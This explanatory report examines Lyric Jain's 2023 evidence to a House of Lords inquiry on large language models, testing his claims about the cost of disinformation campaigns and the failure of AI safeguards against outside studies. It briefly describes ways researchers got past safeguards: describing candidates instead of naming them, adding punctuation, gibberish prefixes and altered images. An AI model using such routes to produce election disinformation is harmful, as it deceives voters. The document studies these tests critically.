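# Lyric Jain and Logically's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models

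## The inquiry, the company and its two pieces of evidence

In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament, held an inquiry into large language models (LLMs), the kind of artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT. One witness was Lyric Jain, founder and chief executive of Logically, a British company that sold services against disinformation. He answered the committee's questions on 19 September 2023, and Logically filed a written submission. Jain's main claims were that AI had cut the cost of a large disinformation campaign from many millions of dollars in 2016 to about $1,000, and that the safeguards in AI models were letting most harmful requests through. He also wanted more detail in UK law on foreign interference. The committee published its report in February 2024.

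Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive people, whereas misinformation is false material spread without that intent. An LLM is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a user's written request, called a prompt. "Generative AI" covers LLMs as well as different technologies such as voice-cloning tools and image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. Witnesses at the hearing moved freely between LLMs and generative AI in general, which matters when a claim about one technology rests on an example of another.

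### The committee and its inquiry

A select committee is a small group of members who study a subject on behalf of the House. It cannot make law or bind ministers. It collects written evidence from people and organisations, and takes oral evidence by questioning witnesses at recorded hearings. It then publishes a report with recommendations, the government replies, and the House may hold a debate. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the debate on this report, held on 21 November 2024 on a motion that the House "takes note" of it. Such a motion does not commit anyone to action. A witness can hope to influence the report, by earning a line in it or perhaps by prompting a recommendation that ministers feel obliged to answer.

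The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee covers the media, digital and creative industries. It opened the LLM inquiry with a call for written evidence at the start of July 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords begin inquiry into large language models*, and closed submissions on 5 September. According to the committee's web page for the inquiry, *Large language models*, the aim was to examine "what needs to happen over the next 1–3 years" for the UK to respond to the opportunities and risks. That included checking whether the work of government and regulators was adequate for the technology as it stood and as it was likely to develop, and looking at what other countries were doing.

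By the end the committee had heard 41 expert witnesses and read over 900 pages of written evidence. It had also held roundtables with smaller businesses and visited Google and UCL Business. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was its specialist adviser. In its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said it had chosen LLMs as a fairly contained case study of generative AI. It concluded broadly that the government had moved too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety and should attend more to commercial opportunity and near-term risks. Jain's evidence was a small part of what the committee received, but it was almost entirely about near-term risks, which the committee was inclined to take seriously.

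### What Logically sold

Jain told the committee that Logically tackles disinformation with a mixture of AI and subject experts. He said its clients included the UK and US governments and social media platforms.

Jain founded Logically in 2017, aged 21, while finishing an engineering degree at Cambridge. He told BusinessCloud, a trade publication, that the "echo chamber" effect during the Brexit debate had prompted the idea. The first product was an app that helped people judge whether what they read online was credible. It drew several hundred thousand users around major elections, by Jain's account in Net Influencer's *How Logically AI Is Turning Narrative Intelligence Into A Decision Layer*, but few people wanted to pay for it. Logically turned to governments, platforms and other large organisations. By September 2021 it employed 120 people and had one of the world's larger fact-checking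 teams, a monitoring product called Logically Intelligence, and UK fact-checking partnerships with TikTok and Facebook.

Logically therefore had a commercial stake in the questions the committee put to Jain. A company that sells disinformation detection gains customers when governments and platforms believe the threat is growing, and it may gain more if the law obliges them to look for it. Jain did not hide this. He named the types of client in his first answer, and when he spoke in favour of labels on election material he said they would make intervention "a lot easier for organisations such as us", as well as for governments and platforms. The commercial interest does not make his evidence wrong, and people who watch influence campaigns for a living may well notice a change before academics do. But much of what Jain reported came from Logically's own monitoring and tests, and those findings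 should carry less weight until someone outside the company has found the same thing.

### What Logically had asked for in 2021

Logically had already given evidence to Parliament in September 2021, when it sent a submission (OSB0094) to the joint committee of both Houses examining the draft Online Safety Bill. The bill was to place duties on online platforms over harmful content and have the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforce them.

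Logically supported the bill's aims but objected to several parts of the draft. The government planned to define the main categories of harm later, in secondary legislation. Logically replied that platforms would then wait perhaps two or three years to make changes they could begin at once. It also said the draft defined "democratic content" so loosely that it could protect misinformation in party or candidate literature. Its most substantial objection was that the duty of care covered only harm to individuals. Logically argued that this would miss the damage done by the campaign against covid vaccines, in which a single post rarely harms an identifiable person but many posts together support the belief that vaccination is needless or dangerous. It proposed that major platforms also be required to have regard for civil discourse, as the draft already required for free expression and privacy.

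On enforcement, Logically wanted platforms to publish figures on the volume, removal and reach of misinformation and disinformation, and qualified outside researchers to audit the reports. It also wanted platforms to keep some types of content, such as conspiracy theories, out of their recommendations.

In OSB0094, its 2021 submission, Logically complained that vague definitions stop platforms from acting. Jain made much the same complaint about the law on foreign interference two years later, so this was a settled position of the company and not a response to ChatGPT. The submission mentions AI as a tool that Logically used and in the discussion of recommendation algorithms, but not as a means of writing disinformation. It therefore does not support Jain's statement to the Lords in September 2023 that Logically had been tracking what looked like LLMs in state-run campaigns "for about two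 years", which would put the start at around the time of OSB0094. It does not contradict him either, since Logically was writing about the duties of platforms and had no particular reason to discuss how propagandists produce their text.

### The company since 2025

Logically no longer exists in its 2023 form. The company lost its contracts with TikTok and Meta and laid off dozens of employees. On 27 June 2025 administrators from Begbies Traynor took charge of TheLogically Ltd, Logically's legal entity, according to the official notice in The Gazette, *Appointment of Administrators* (2025). They sold the business in a "pre-pack", a sale arranged before the administration begins, to Kreatur Ltd, a company run by Ashwin Kumaraswamy, who had been an early investor in Logically and one of its directors. In UKTN's *AI fact-checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025), a spokesperson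 said that Kreatur had acquired the core technology, the brand and key assets, and that the deal preserved more than 50 full-time jobs. Logically had raised almost £30 million from investors.

Accounts of why the company failed differ in emphasis. UKTN cites earlier reporting in The Times that the platforms had ended the contracts for "commercial reasons". Meta announced in 2025 that it would stop working with independent fact-checkers, whom its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described as too politically biased. Jain blames cuts to trust and safety budgets, the money platforms spend on policing content, which he says fell by more than half at some companies. A source quoted by BusinessCloud said that fact-checking for platforms had never been attractive business and that Logically was already winding it down in favour of corporate and government customers. On all these accounts the company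 failed because customers stopped paying for a service, which has little bearing on whether Jain described the threat correctly in 2023.

The brand continues under the new owner. Logically's *LLMs.txt* (2026), a page of company facts for AI systems, names Kreatur as the parent company and describes the product as "narrative decision intelligence". The main customers are governments, which use it for purposes such as national security, defence and public safety.

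Jain's position is less clear. In October 2024, eight months before the administration, he ceased to be a "person with significant control" of the old company, the official term for someone who holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes or has comparable influence. Companies House's *THELOGICALLY LTD* shows that Melody Ai Limited took that status on the same day. This can happen when an owner moves shares into a holding company, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Jain had sold his stake. In December 2025, Companies House's *Lyric JAIN* still listed him as a director of TheLogically Ltd, although the administrators now controlled the company. It did not list an appointment at Kreatur.

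He nevertheless appears to have stayed with the business. An undated page on Logically's website gives his title as chief executive, although the text may be older than the sale. In the Net Influencer interview, also undated but apparently later than the sale, he speaks for the company and explains its products. Logically's customers had changed by then, and he uses the $1,000 figure again, this time for attacks on a company's brand or share price.

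### The written submission and the hearing

Logically's written submission to the LLM inquiry is LLM0062. The committee's report cites it as one of the sources for a statement about mass-produced text and deepfakes that are hard to spot. Deepfakes are realistic AI-made fakes of real people's faces or voices.

Jain's oral evidence is in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The committee held two sessions that afternoon. The first, with witnesses from IBM, BT and two smaller firms, dealt with the benefits of LLMs. Jain was on the second panel, which was due to cover immediate risks, the case for catastrophic risk and wider challenges, according to the committee's notice, *Large language models* (2023). The other witnesses on his panel were Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley;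 Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, a company that builds and sells LLMs; and Chris Anley, chief scientist of the cybersecurity business NCC Group.

The transcript numbers the exchanges from Question 21 to Question 28. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the committee, warned at the start that not every witness would answer every question. Jain spoke under five of the eight numbers:

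- **Question 21**, where the witnesses introduced themselves.
- **Question 24**, on immediate risks. Here Jain gave the $1,000 estimate. He also forecast more "hyper-realistic" disinformation, which even experts would struggle to recognise, and well-timed operations around elections or international crises.
- **Question 26**, on how well people understood the risks and whether there were early warning signs. Jain reported that 85% of the disinformation prompts in a Logically test had got past the models' safeguards, and he described how campaigns around the coming elections would probably unfold.
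- **Question 27**, on what government should do. Jain's proposals concerned the foreign interference offence and labels on election material.
- **Question 28**, where the discussion turned to a national AI body. Jain thought one would help with problems that cut across sectors, but wanted real authority left with the sector regulators because they could act faster.

Questions 22, 23 and 25 went to Russell and Blunsom and were largely about existential risk and the limits of what anyone knows about AI.

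In his answer on immediate risks, Jain said Logically had seen a "significant uptick" over the previous two quarters in campaigns using deceptive profiles, content or interactions with audiences. He spoke of "something that looks like large language models" in campaigns driven by nation states. The hedge is important because outside observers usually have to infer from a post's style, volume or timing that a machine wrote it. Jain named no campaign or country and gave no count that another researcher could check.

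The other witnesses supported parts of this picture. Russell, a leading AI researcher with no counter-disinformation product to sell, said disinformation had been "on my list as the number one risk" among the immediate ones and that Jain had covered it very well. He agreed with the ranking but added no observations of his own about disinformation, going straight on to biological weapons and the weakness of safety training in LLMs.

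Blunsom put LLMs in the "limited risk" category, by which he meant anything short of human extinction, and ranked national security high within it. Unlike Jain, he distinguished the risks of text from those of generated images and audio. He thought images and audio posed the clearest short-term dangers, audio because few people knew that software could already copy a voice perfectly. Readers do not trust text by default in the way they trust what they see and hear, so he thought its problems were "mostly around scale", meaning whether LLMs would let someone run a bigger misinformation campaign than before. This fits Jain's prediction about volume quite well. It fits less well with treating "hyper-realistic" disinformation as a risk of LLMs in particular, since the realism people usually fear is that of pictures, video and sound. Blunsom's employer sold LLMs, so he too had an interest in how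 the risks of text were distinguished from those of other media.

Anley, whose firm NCC Group responds to a large number of cyberattacks, gave the most cautious evidence. NCC Group was seeing "little to no direct evidence" of AI in the incidents it handled, though its wider research had found anecdotal evidence of attackers using generative AI for fake emails, fake websites and cloned voices. Anley judged that LLMs made attackers slightly more efficient and slightly more capable, and that the overall increase in cybersecurity risk was small to moderate, though worth watching because ransomware had already made the background risk so high. Fraud and hacking differ from political disinformation, and AI could have been transforming one while barely affecting the other. But Anley told the committee which findings came from the firm's own cases and which were second-hand, so it could weigh them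 accordingly, whereas Jain mixed Logically's observations, the opinion of unnamed experts and his own forecasts in a single answer.

The committee did not try to distinguish between the two pieces of evidence. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, who had asked about immediate risks, called Jain's reply "dangerously clear" and turned to Blunsom. After Jain gave the 85% figure, Baroness Healy of Primrose Hill thanked him and the session moved to the next question. No member asked which experts the $1,000 figure came from, or what Logically had counted as a prompt getting through.

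## The claim that a 2016-scale campaign could be repeated for $1,000

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran a covert social media campaign around the 2016 US presidential election. Its employees posed as Americans, built up pages on divisive subjects such as immigration and race, and bought adverts to promote them. Jain told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (Question 24) that the campaign had cost "some $10 million to $20 million", and that experts believed somebody could now replicate such a campaign for about $1,000. Success would therefore no longer depend on having a state's money and staff, and anyone with a few thousand dollars, or even a few hundred, could try it.

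In his answer to Question 26, Jain said the saving would come from early content creation, messaging and A/B testing (showing different versions of a message to different audiences to see which works better). He said between 60% and 80% of the original money had been spent on this work, and that AI could now automate all of it. He did not say what the $1,000 would pay for or give the committee any other calculation behind the figure.

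### The arithmetic

Going from $10 million to $1,000 is a ten-thousandfold fall, and from $20 million it is twenty-thousandfold. Jain's split supports a much smaller one.

| Original cost | Share on content and testing | Content and testing | Everything else | Fall in total cost if content and testing become free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 60% | $6 million | $4 million | 2.5 times |
| $10 million | 80% | $8 million | $2 million | 5 times |
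| $20 million | 60% | $12 million | $8 million | 2.5 times |
| $20 million | 80% | $16 million | $4 million | 5 times |

Even with free content, a campaign on this scale would cost between $2 million and $8 million. For the total to fall to $1,000, "everything else" would also have to become 2,000 to 8,000 times cheaper, and Jain gave no reason why it would.

This is slightly unfair to Jain, because some of the remainder was presumably spent on office space and management for the people who wrote the content, and those costs would also fall if AI replaced them. His own figures support a saving by a factor of 2.5 to 5, but AI might well save more.

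But Jain probably went too far in counting A/B testing among the tasks a machine can take over entirely. A model can write 500 versions of a slogan in minutes, but to find out which version works, a campaign has to show them to people, and for that it needs accounts with followers or money for adverts. The Internet Research Agency also needed an audience for its measurements. Its staff tracked the size of online groups, how often they posted, and how many comments and responses each post drew, according to the US indictment of February 2018, whose full text is in the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry*.

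### What the agency spent

Court documents support Jain's figure of $10 million to $20 million, but the spending they describe covered more than the US campaign. According to the indictment, the agency's monthly budget for what its funders called Project Lakhta exceeded 73 million roubles ($1.25 million) by September 2016, a rate of about $15 million a year. An FBI agent later put actual spending for 2016 at about $12 million, in an affidavit that forms part of the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against the project's chief accountant.

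Project Lakhta, however, also targeted audiences in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union. The FBI agent swore that only some of its activities were directed at the United States, and neither document gives a separate total for those activities.

The Russian business outlet RBC reported in October 2017 that the US operation had cost $2.3 million and employed up to 90 people, according to Nextgov's *Russia’s Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017). The $2.3 million covered two years, and most of it was spent on staff in Russia, according to Techdirt's *New Whistleblowers Highlight How Russia's Information War On U.S. Was Larger Than Initially Reported* (2017). About $120,000 went to social media promotion and $80,000 to supporting American activists, who did not suspect where the money came from.

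RBC relied at least partly on unnamed sources, but its figures hang together. The indictment has more than 80 employees on the US project by July 2016. Writers earned roughly $1,000 a month, so 90 of them would have cost about $2.2 million over two years, close to what remains of the $2.3 million after promotion and activists. (This is only a rough check, since the team was not at full strength throughout and managers earned more.)

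If RBC was right, Jain's starting figure was four to nine times too high for the campaign he was describing. But labour would have made up an even larger share of the cost than he said, which helps his argument. If AI had replaced every employee at no cost, the bill would have fallen by a factor of about 11, to the $200,000 spent on promotion and activists, which is still 200 times Jain's figure of $1,000.

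No public document confirms the split of 60% to 80%. The accountant's budgets included office rent, domain names, proxy servers to disguise where users were connecting from, paid bloggers, and software for managing posts and gaining followers. Advertising was a small item, at about $66,000 on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2018, out of a proposed budget of more than $10 million for the whole project.

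### What $1,000 could buy

A month before Jain's hearing, Musser (2023), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated how much LLMs would save a propagandist. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* divided reported wages for Russian propaganda workers, from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, by reported output, from 5 to 25 posts an hour. By this estimate, a post written by a person cost between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents. A post of similar length from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, cost about a quarter of a cent.

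At that price, $1,000 would have bought about 400,000 posts. GPT-3.5, an older model, cost a thirtieth as much, so the same money would have bought about 12 million. Musser estimated from the data Twitter had released by the end of 2021 that Russian state-affiliated accounts had posted around 5 million tweets, which was probably an undercount. Jain's $1,000 was therefore a realistic price for the raw text in 2023.

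Musser doubted that most propagandists would publish raw text. In the more likely arrangement, a person reads each draft and approves, edits or rejects it. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *α* how many times faster the person can review a draft than write one, *p* the share of drafts that are usable, and *IC* the cost of running the model for one draft. Using AI saves money when

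(*w*/*αL* + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*.

The left side is the cost of generating and reviewing one draft, divided by *p* because the operator also pays for rejected drafts. Since *IC* is tiny compared with wages, the condition is roughly *α* > 1/*p*. If only one draft in four is usable, the reviewer has to review drafts more than four times as fast as a writer could write them.

Musser had little evidence for *α* and tried values from 2 to 10. On average, AI began to save money once a quarter of its drafts were usable. With three-quarters usable, content costs fell by just over two-thirds, a saving of more than $3 million on ten million posts. The remaining cost would still be well over $1 million, nearly all of it reviewers' wages. A propagandist can avoid those wages by reviewing nothing, which Musser thought could work where the aim was only to distract people and the quality of the posts did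 not matter.

The calculation covers content only. Musser warned that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the material. Creating accounts has since turned out to be very cheap, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Platforms try to tie each account to a real phone by texting it a code, but online services rent out throwaway numbers that receive the code, typically for less than 30 US cents. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the Cambridge researchers who tracked the market for a year, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives average prices of 8 cents for Facebook and 10 cents for X or Instagram, so $1,000 would pay for about 10,000 attempts on X, though not all would work. The University of Cambridge reported that when the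 researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers succeeded 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

AI has also made it cheaper to make such accounts look like real people. In July 2024 the US Justice Department described a network of nearly 1,000 X accounts posing as fictitious Americans. An editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT had organised it, according to Security Management's *Russian Bot Farm Allegedly Used AI to Impersonate Americans Online*. CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* reports that the operators used AI to create the profiles.

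An audience is harder to get. The Internet Research Agency began its American work in 2014, and by 2016 many of its groups had hundreds of thousands of followers. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017) reports RBC's finding that the agency's material reached 30 million people a week at the height of the campaign. Somebody with $1,000, a good model and several thousand new accounts could match the agency's output in 2023, but nothing in Jain's evidence suggests that they could reach as many people.

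### How the committee restated the estimate

In paragraph 124 of its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote that Jain had estimated that the Russian campaign had cost "at least $10 million", whereas private individuals could now generate "comparable disinformation materials" for $1,000. Jain had spoken of replicating campaigns. The committee did not explain the change, which may have been only a paraphrase, but the narrower claim is much easier to defend. It covers posts, articles and pictures, but not accounts, followers or results, and at Musser's prices $1,000 bought a great many posts.

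The comparison is uneven, however, because it sets the price of materials now against the price of an entire campaign in 2016. A fair comparison would have used only the part of the 2016 cost that went on content. The committee left out Jain's breakdown of the costs, so readers of its report have no way to notice the problem.

The committee's other changes made the claim less accurate. Jain had said that experts believed the $1,000 figure, but the committee presented it as his own estimate. It also dropped his upper figure. The figure of "at least $10 million" for a campaign against the US election is hard to reconcile with spending of about $12 million across several countries. A footnote cites the US intelligence agencies' assessment of January 2017, but as background on Russian activities, not as a source for the cost.

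### The forecasts for the 2024 elections

Jain also predicted far more disinformation over the next 18 months or so, to about March 2025, with more of it "hyper-realistic". He thought some well-timed fakes might set off an unforeseen crisis around an election. He expected election disinformation to follow a familiar pattern. Before the vote, false stories would discourage people from taking part. On polling day, locally targeted messages would tell voters that the election was off or their polling station had moved. Afterwards, there would be claims that the result had been stolen or hacked.

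Jain said that this was an existing playbook and that he expected the same narratives as in previous years. That was a safe prediction, so its coming true would be weak evidence of AI's effect. His forecast of greater volume and realism was bolder, though the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar one in November 2023. It predicted that people would almost certainly use LLMs to fabricate content and that deepfake campaigns would probably become more advanced before the next general election.

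That election came in July 2024. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, told MPs in the House of Commons Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that Stockwell's team had found 16 cases of deepfakes or other AI-made disinformation going viral during the whole campaign. Stockwell also cited a survey by colleagues in which about 6% of UK voters could recall seeing a specific political deepfake. The sophisticated fake that many people had feared, released days before the vote to destroy a candidate, did not appear.

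More recent figures are also low. During the local elections of May 2026, the Electoral Commission, which oversees UK elections, ran a pilot scheme to detect political deepfakes. It analysed 900,000 posts and found ten worrying examples, Stockwell said, including material that could mislead people about how to vote.

In a written answer in January 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra responded to a peer who had asked what assessment the government had made of the scale and impact of political misinformation made with AI. She said that "recent UK elections did not see the scale and sophistication of AI anticipated", though the issue remained important (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026). She gave the government's view but cited no figures to support it.

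The companies also gave reassuring accounts of 2024 as a whole. Meta concluded that the risks "did not materialize in a significant way", and Anthropic reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of the use of its models, rising to just over 1% shortly before the US vote. Neither company is a neutral judge of its own products. A share of total use is also a poor measure of harm, since it presumably includes ordinary questions about elections, and even a tiny share of heavy use may be a lot of propaganda.

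All of this counts against Jain's forecast of realism, at least for the UK, but it has much less bearing on his forecast of volume. The British figures mostly concern deepfakes, whereas LLMs typically produce ordinary text, which nobody can count reliably because it looks like everyone else's. Recall surveys also miss voters who were completely deceived, since they would not report having seen a deepfake. The committee's chair, Florence Eshalomi, touched on this problem when she asked how many of the 6% had recognised what they saw as fake.

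Some evidence to the same committee points the other way. Marianna Spring, a BBC correspondent who investigates social media, described accounts only about six months old whose AI fakes drew millions of views for a single post. Much of the material made British cities look as if they were falling apart. Quite a few people told the BBC that such content had affected how they voted in the local elections. These are individual reports, and people can misjudge what changed their minds, but unlike the counts of deepfakes, the reports concern votes.

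Spring traced many of the videos to people in Sri Lanka, Vietnam and the Maldives. Some had political motives, while others wanted clicks or thought the videos were funny. Jain claimed that cheap tools would let in people without state backing, and Spring's findings fit that claim better than anything in the 2024 figures does. Stockwell also thought low numbers could mislead. Deepfakes had prompted violent comments against MPs, and there had been deepfake pornography of women in Parliament, which does damage whether or not it changes any votes.

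The Nottingham AI Safety Initiative told the inquiry that "the 2024 baseline will not hold", and asked for quarterly public threat assessments. Regular measurement would help, because the viral cases, the survey and the 2026 pilot each measured something different and cannot show whether the problem is growing.

### Output, reach and opinion

Studies of particular influence operations show more clearly what AI has changed. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed a range of cases for Graphika, a company that investigates such operations, and found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation that uses LLMs to rewrite and translate articles from real news outlets, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Shadow Play, a network promoting pro-China views, had at least 30 YouTube channels and by 2023 had produced more than 4,500 videos with AI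 voiceovers.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that the quality was poor, with bad grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and near-identical headlines across supposedly independent sites. Some CopyCop articles still contained the prompts that had produced them. Stockwell gave MPs a similar example, in which Russian operators targeting Britain had left in an instruction to the effect that Russia is good and Ukraine is bad. Mistakes like these suggest that nobody read the text before publishing it. Skipping that check brings a campaign's costs down towards Jain's figure, but it is also one reason researchers catch such campaigns.

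Reach also remained limited, judging by publicly visible likes, shares and comments. Shadow Play and CopyCop are possible exceptions. Shadow Play's channels collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, although Sadek and Fulde-Hardy did not think this reflected genuine engagement. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged that CopyCop had achieved very high visibility even though its posts drew little response.

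Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that published many more articles, on more topics, after it adopted generative AI. Wack said in PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the researchers had thought the extra volume might make the work sloppier, but that readers found the AI-assisted articles as plausible and persuasive as the earlier ones.

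The two findings are compatible because Graphika's researchers looked at visible flaws and engagement across many operations, while Wack and colleagues looked at how readers judged articles from one site. An article can convince its readers even if it has very few of them. A cheap campaign can therefore be well made, but finding an audience is still the difficult part. None of these studies measured whether an operation changed public opinion or votes.

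### The "influence GPT"

Jain last predicted an "influence GPT", his term for a system that would take an instruction to make one group of people distrust another, then plan and run the whole campaign itself. He said that no such system existed in September 2023, but that the industry expected something like it in 12 to 18 months, which would be March 2025 at the latest.

The closest known match is GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose internal papers leaked in 2025. The company claimed to have built AI into systems that collect data, profile individual users and write messages tailored to them. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy took the papers as a sign of what such groups are working towards, but in November 2025 they had "not yet observed compelling evidence" of a campaign of that kind. Operators had used AI for parts of the work, mainly writing content and inventing personas.

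The forecast was at least eight months early, judging by the public record. That record includes only operations that someone detected, and a system as good as the one Jain described would be harder to detect than a website with the prompt still in its text. The lack of a documented case also doesn't show whether current models could do what he described.

Jain worried particularly that states would invest heavily in building such a system. Musser's calculations suggest they would not need to. Free models, which smaller groups can also download, are so much cheaper to adapt that even a government running many large operations a year would be unlikely to recover the cost of training its own for the purpose.

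## The claim that safeguards let 85% of disinformation prompts through

Most publicly available AI models have safeguards, but Jain told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (Question 26) that these were "not very effective". He said Logically had recently released research in which it tried a random sample of disinformation on models with safeguards, and 85% of the prompts "were passed through and could create disinformation".

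Jain did not say which models Logically had tested. Baroness Healy had asked about foundation models, which include both LLMs and models that work with images. But the inquiry was about LLMs, and he had just referred to Russell's evidence on how easily people could trick AI models, so his listeners probably took the 85% figure to be about chatbots.

### The study behind the figure

Jain was probably describing Logically's *New Research Reveals Scale of Threat Posed by AI-generated Images* (2023), a study of image generators released about eight weeks before the hearing. It reported that Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion accepted more than 85% of prompts for pictures that could serve as evidence for false or misleading claims. Jain did not name the study, but the figure, subject and date fit. However, he spoke of a random sample, whereas Logically described a range of narratives that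 were either emerging or familiar from earlier elections. That does not sound random, and a different selection could have produced a different rate.

The prompts concerned elections in the US, the UK and India. The American prompts included claims of a stolen election, and the Indian ones included claims that parties had hacked voting machines. The British prompts centred on crime, immigration and civil unrest, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024).

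The fullest figures are for the US. All three tools accepted 20 of 22 American narratives (91%) at the first attempt, according to The Next Web's *Generative AI could undermine upcoming elections in US and India, startup warns* (2023). Stable Diffusion refused no requests. Midjourney and DALL-E 2 refused requests for images of the financier George Soros, the politician Nancy Pelosi and the announcement of a new pandemic. Midjourney had the strictest moderation and made the best pictures. Most of the images were far from photorealistic, and Logically itself described them as largely of poor quality.

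Neither Logically's announcement nor the press coverage gives the total number of prompts. With only 22 American narratives, the total may have been small enough that a few refusals could change the rate by several percentage points.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

An acceptance rate is the number of prompts a model carries out divided by the number tried, so a picture full of obvious errors counts the same as one that could pass for a press photograph.

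The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used a stricter measure in March 2024. Its researchers wrote 40 prompts about the coming US presidential election and tried each one on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and DreamStudio, for 160 runs in all. They began with a plain request and then tried to get round the safeguards, for example by describing a candidate instead of naming one. They counted a run as a failure only if the picture matched the request and at least two of three researchers agreed that it looked realistic and could mislead people. The tools failed in 41% of runs.

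DreamStudio is the most useful case because it was Stability AI's own website for Stable Diffusion, which had refused nothing in Logically's test. DreamStudio rarely refused CCDH's requests either, so it would have scored close to 100% on Logically's measure. Yet it produced a realistic, misleading picture in only 35% of runs, because many of its images contained visible mistakes.

The two studies used different prompts and some different tools, so the gap between 85% and 41% has more than one cause. But CCDH's researchers had a second try at each prompt, which should have raised their figure.

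In both studies, the safeguards mainly protected well-known people. In CCDH's test, prompts about voting produced misleading images 59% of the time. The overall figures imply a rate of about 24% for prompts about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, all of which ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked. Midjourney later pledged to block images of both candidates, but CCDH's *Fake Image Factories II* reports that it still produced misleading ones in half of the tests, and that adding punctuation to the prompt was sometimes enough to get around the block.

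Requests for pictures about voting get through partly because they are often harmless in themselves. Logically's prompts included a man carrying ballots, which a newspaper might want as an illustration. The picture becomes disinformation when somebody adds a false caption, which isn't part of the prompt. Kyle Walter, who wrote the Logically study, accepted some of this. He said in VOA's *Image-Based AI Tools Can Help Sow Mistrust in Elections, Report Finds* that not "every single thing should be moderated", but that the tools had a major blind spot for fake evidence. A high acceptance rate can therefore reflect weak safeguards, harmless-looking prompts, or both.

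The rate can also understate the danger. Logically argued that even crude pictures can do damage. In May 2023, for example, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, and the US stock market briefly dipped before officials confirmed that nothing had happened. An average across several tools also matters little to a propagandist, who needs only one that accepts the prompt.

### From 85% to "only 15 per cent"

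In paragraph 124 of its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote that, according to Jain, safeguards were "preventing only 15 per cent" of requests related to disinformation. That roughly matches the claim that 85% got through. But Jain had described a test that Logically ran on a sample of prompts. The committee's sentence mentions no research or sample, so it reads like a measurement of how safeguards were performing in ordinary use. The figure also came from image generators alone. Few readers would guess this in a report called *Large language models and generative AI*, even though the paragraph begins by referring to generative AI, a term that covers image tools.

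Two paragraphs earlier, the committee had distinguished more carefully between kinds of model. It said that LLMs could produce text on a new scale, while models that also handle pictures and sound could produce deepfakes. If it had known which tools Logically tested, it could easily have put the 85% figure with the second group.

The footnote is also wrong. It cites Questions 24–25, but Jain gave the figure at Question 26 and did not speak under Question 25. The cited passage contains the $1,000 estimate but nothing about how many prompts got through.

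The committee did cite Question 26 in paragraph 114, where it wrote that most models have some safeguards but that these "are not robust and can be circumvented". It supported this with Jain's answer and a *New Scientist* article about GPT-4 giving advice on terrorist attacks when asked in Zulu. The statement was correct, but Jain's figure was weak support for it. Circumventing a safeguard means making a model do something it would otherwise refuse, and the models already accepted most of Logically's American prompts.

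The committee had better evidence, directly about LLMs, from the same hearing. Russell said (Question 24) that several research groups, including his own, had got past the safety training of LLMs by putting a particular string of gibberish before a question. They had also found that an invisibly altered picture of the Eiffel Tower would make a system answer any question, including those it had been trained to refuse.

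The committee also noted that no standardised safety benchmarks existed. That may help explain why it relied on one company's number.

### Whether the figure was right for text

Williams and colleagues review several earlier studies that had tested LLMs and found similar results. In one, GPT-3 carried out 80 of 102 requests for disinformation tweets, or 78%. In another, published in 2023, ChatGPT wrote content for 98 out of 100 false narratives and Google's Bard for 80. Jain could have given the committee a similarly alarming figure for text.

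Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute, then ran a larger test, set in Britain. Their dataset, DisElect, has 2,200 malicious prompts. Half concern false voting information, such as a changed polling date in a named town, and the other half claims about real MPs, such as an arrest. The prompts follow the stages of a small campaign, asking for the opening of a news article, a profile for a fake social media account, a post reacting to the news and a reply agreeing with the post. The researchers gave all of these prompts, along with 50 ordinary questions about elections, to 13 LLMs released between 2019 and April 2024.

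Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorted the responses. In a sample of 100 that the researchers also labelled by hand, it was 96% accurate on refusals and 86% accurate on the other categories. One of those other categories was the "soft refusal", in which a model avoids doing what the user wanted without declining, for instance by writing something neutral.

| Response, across all 13 models | Claims about MPs | False voting information |
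|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| Soft refusal | 17.5% | 21.4% |
| Everything else (compliant or incoherent) | 70.1% | 71.8% |

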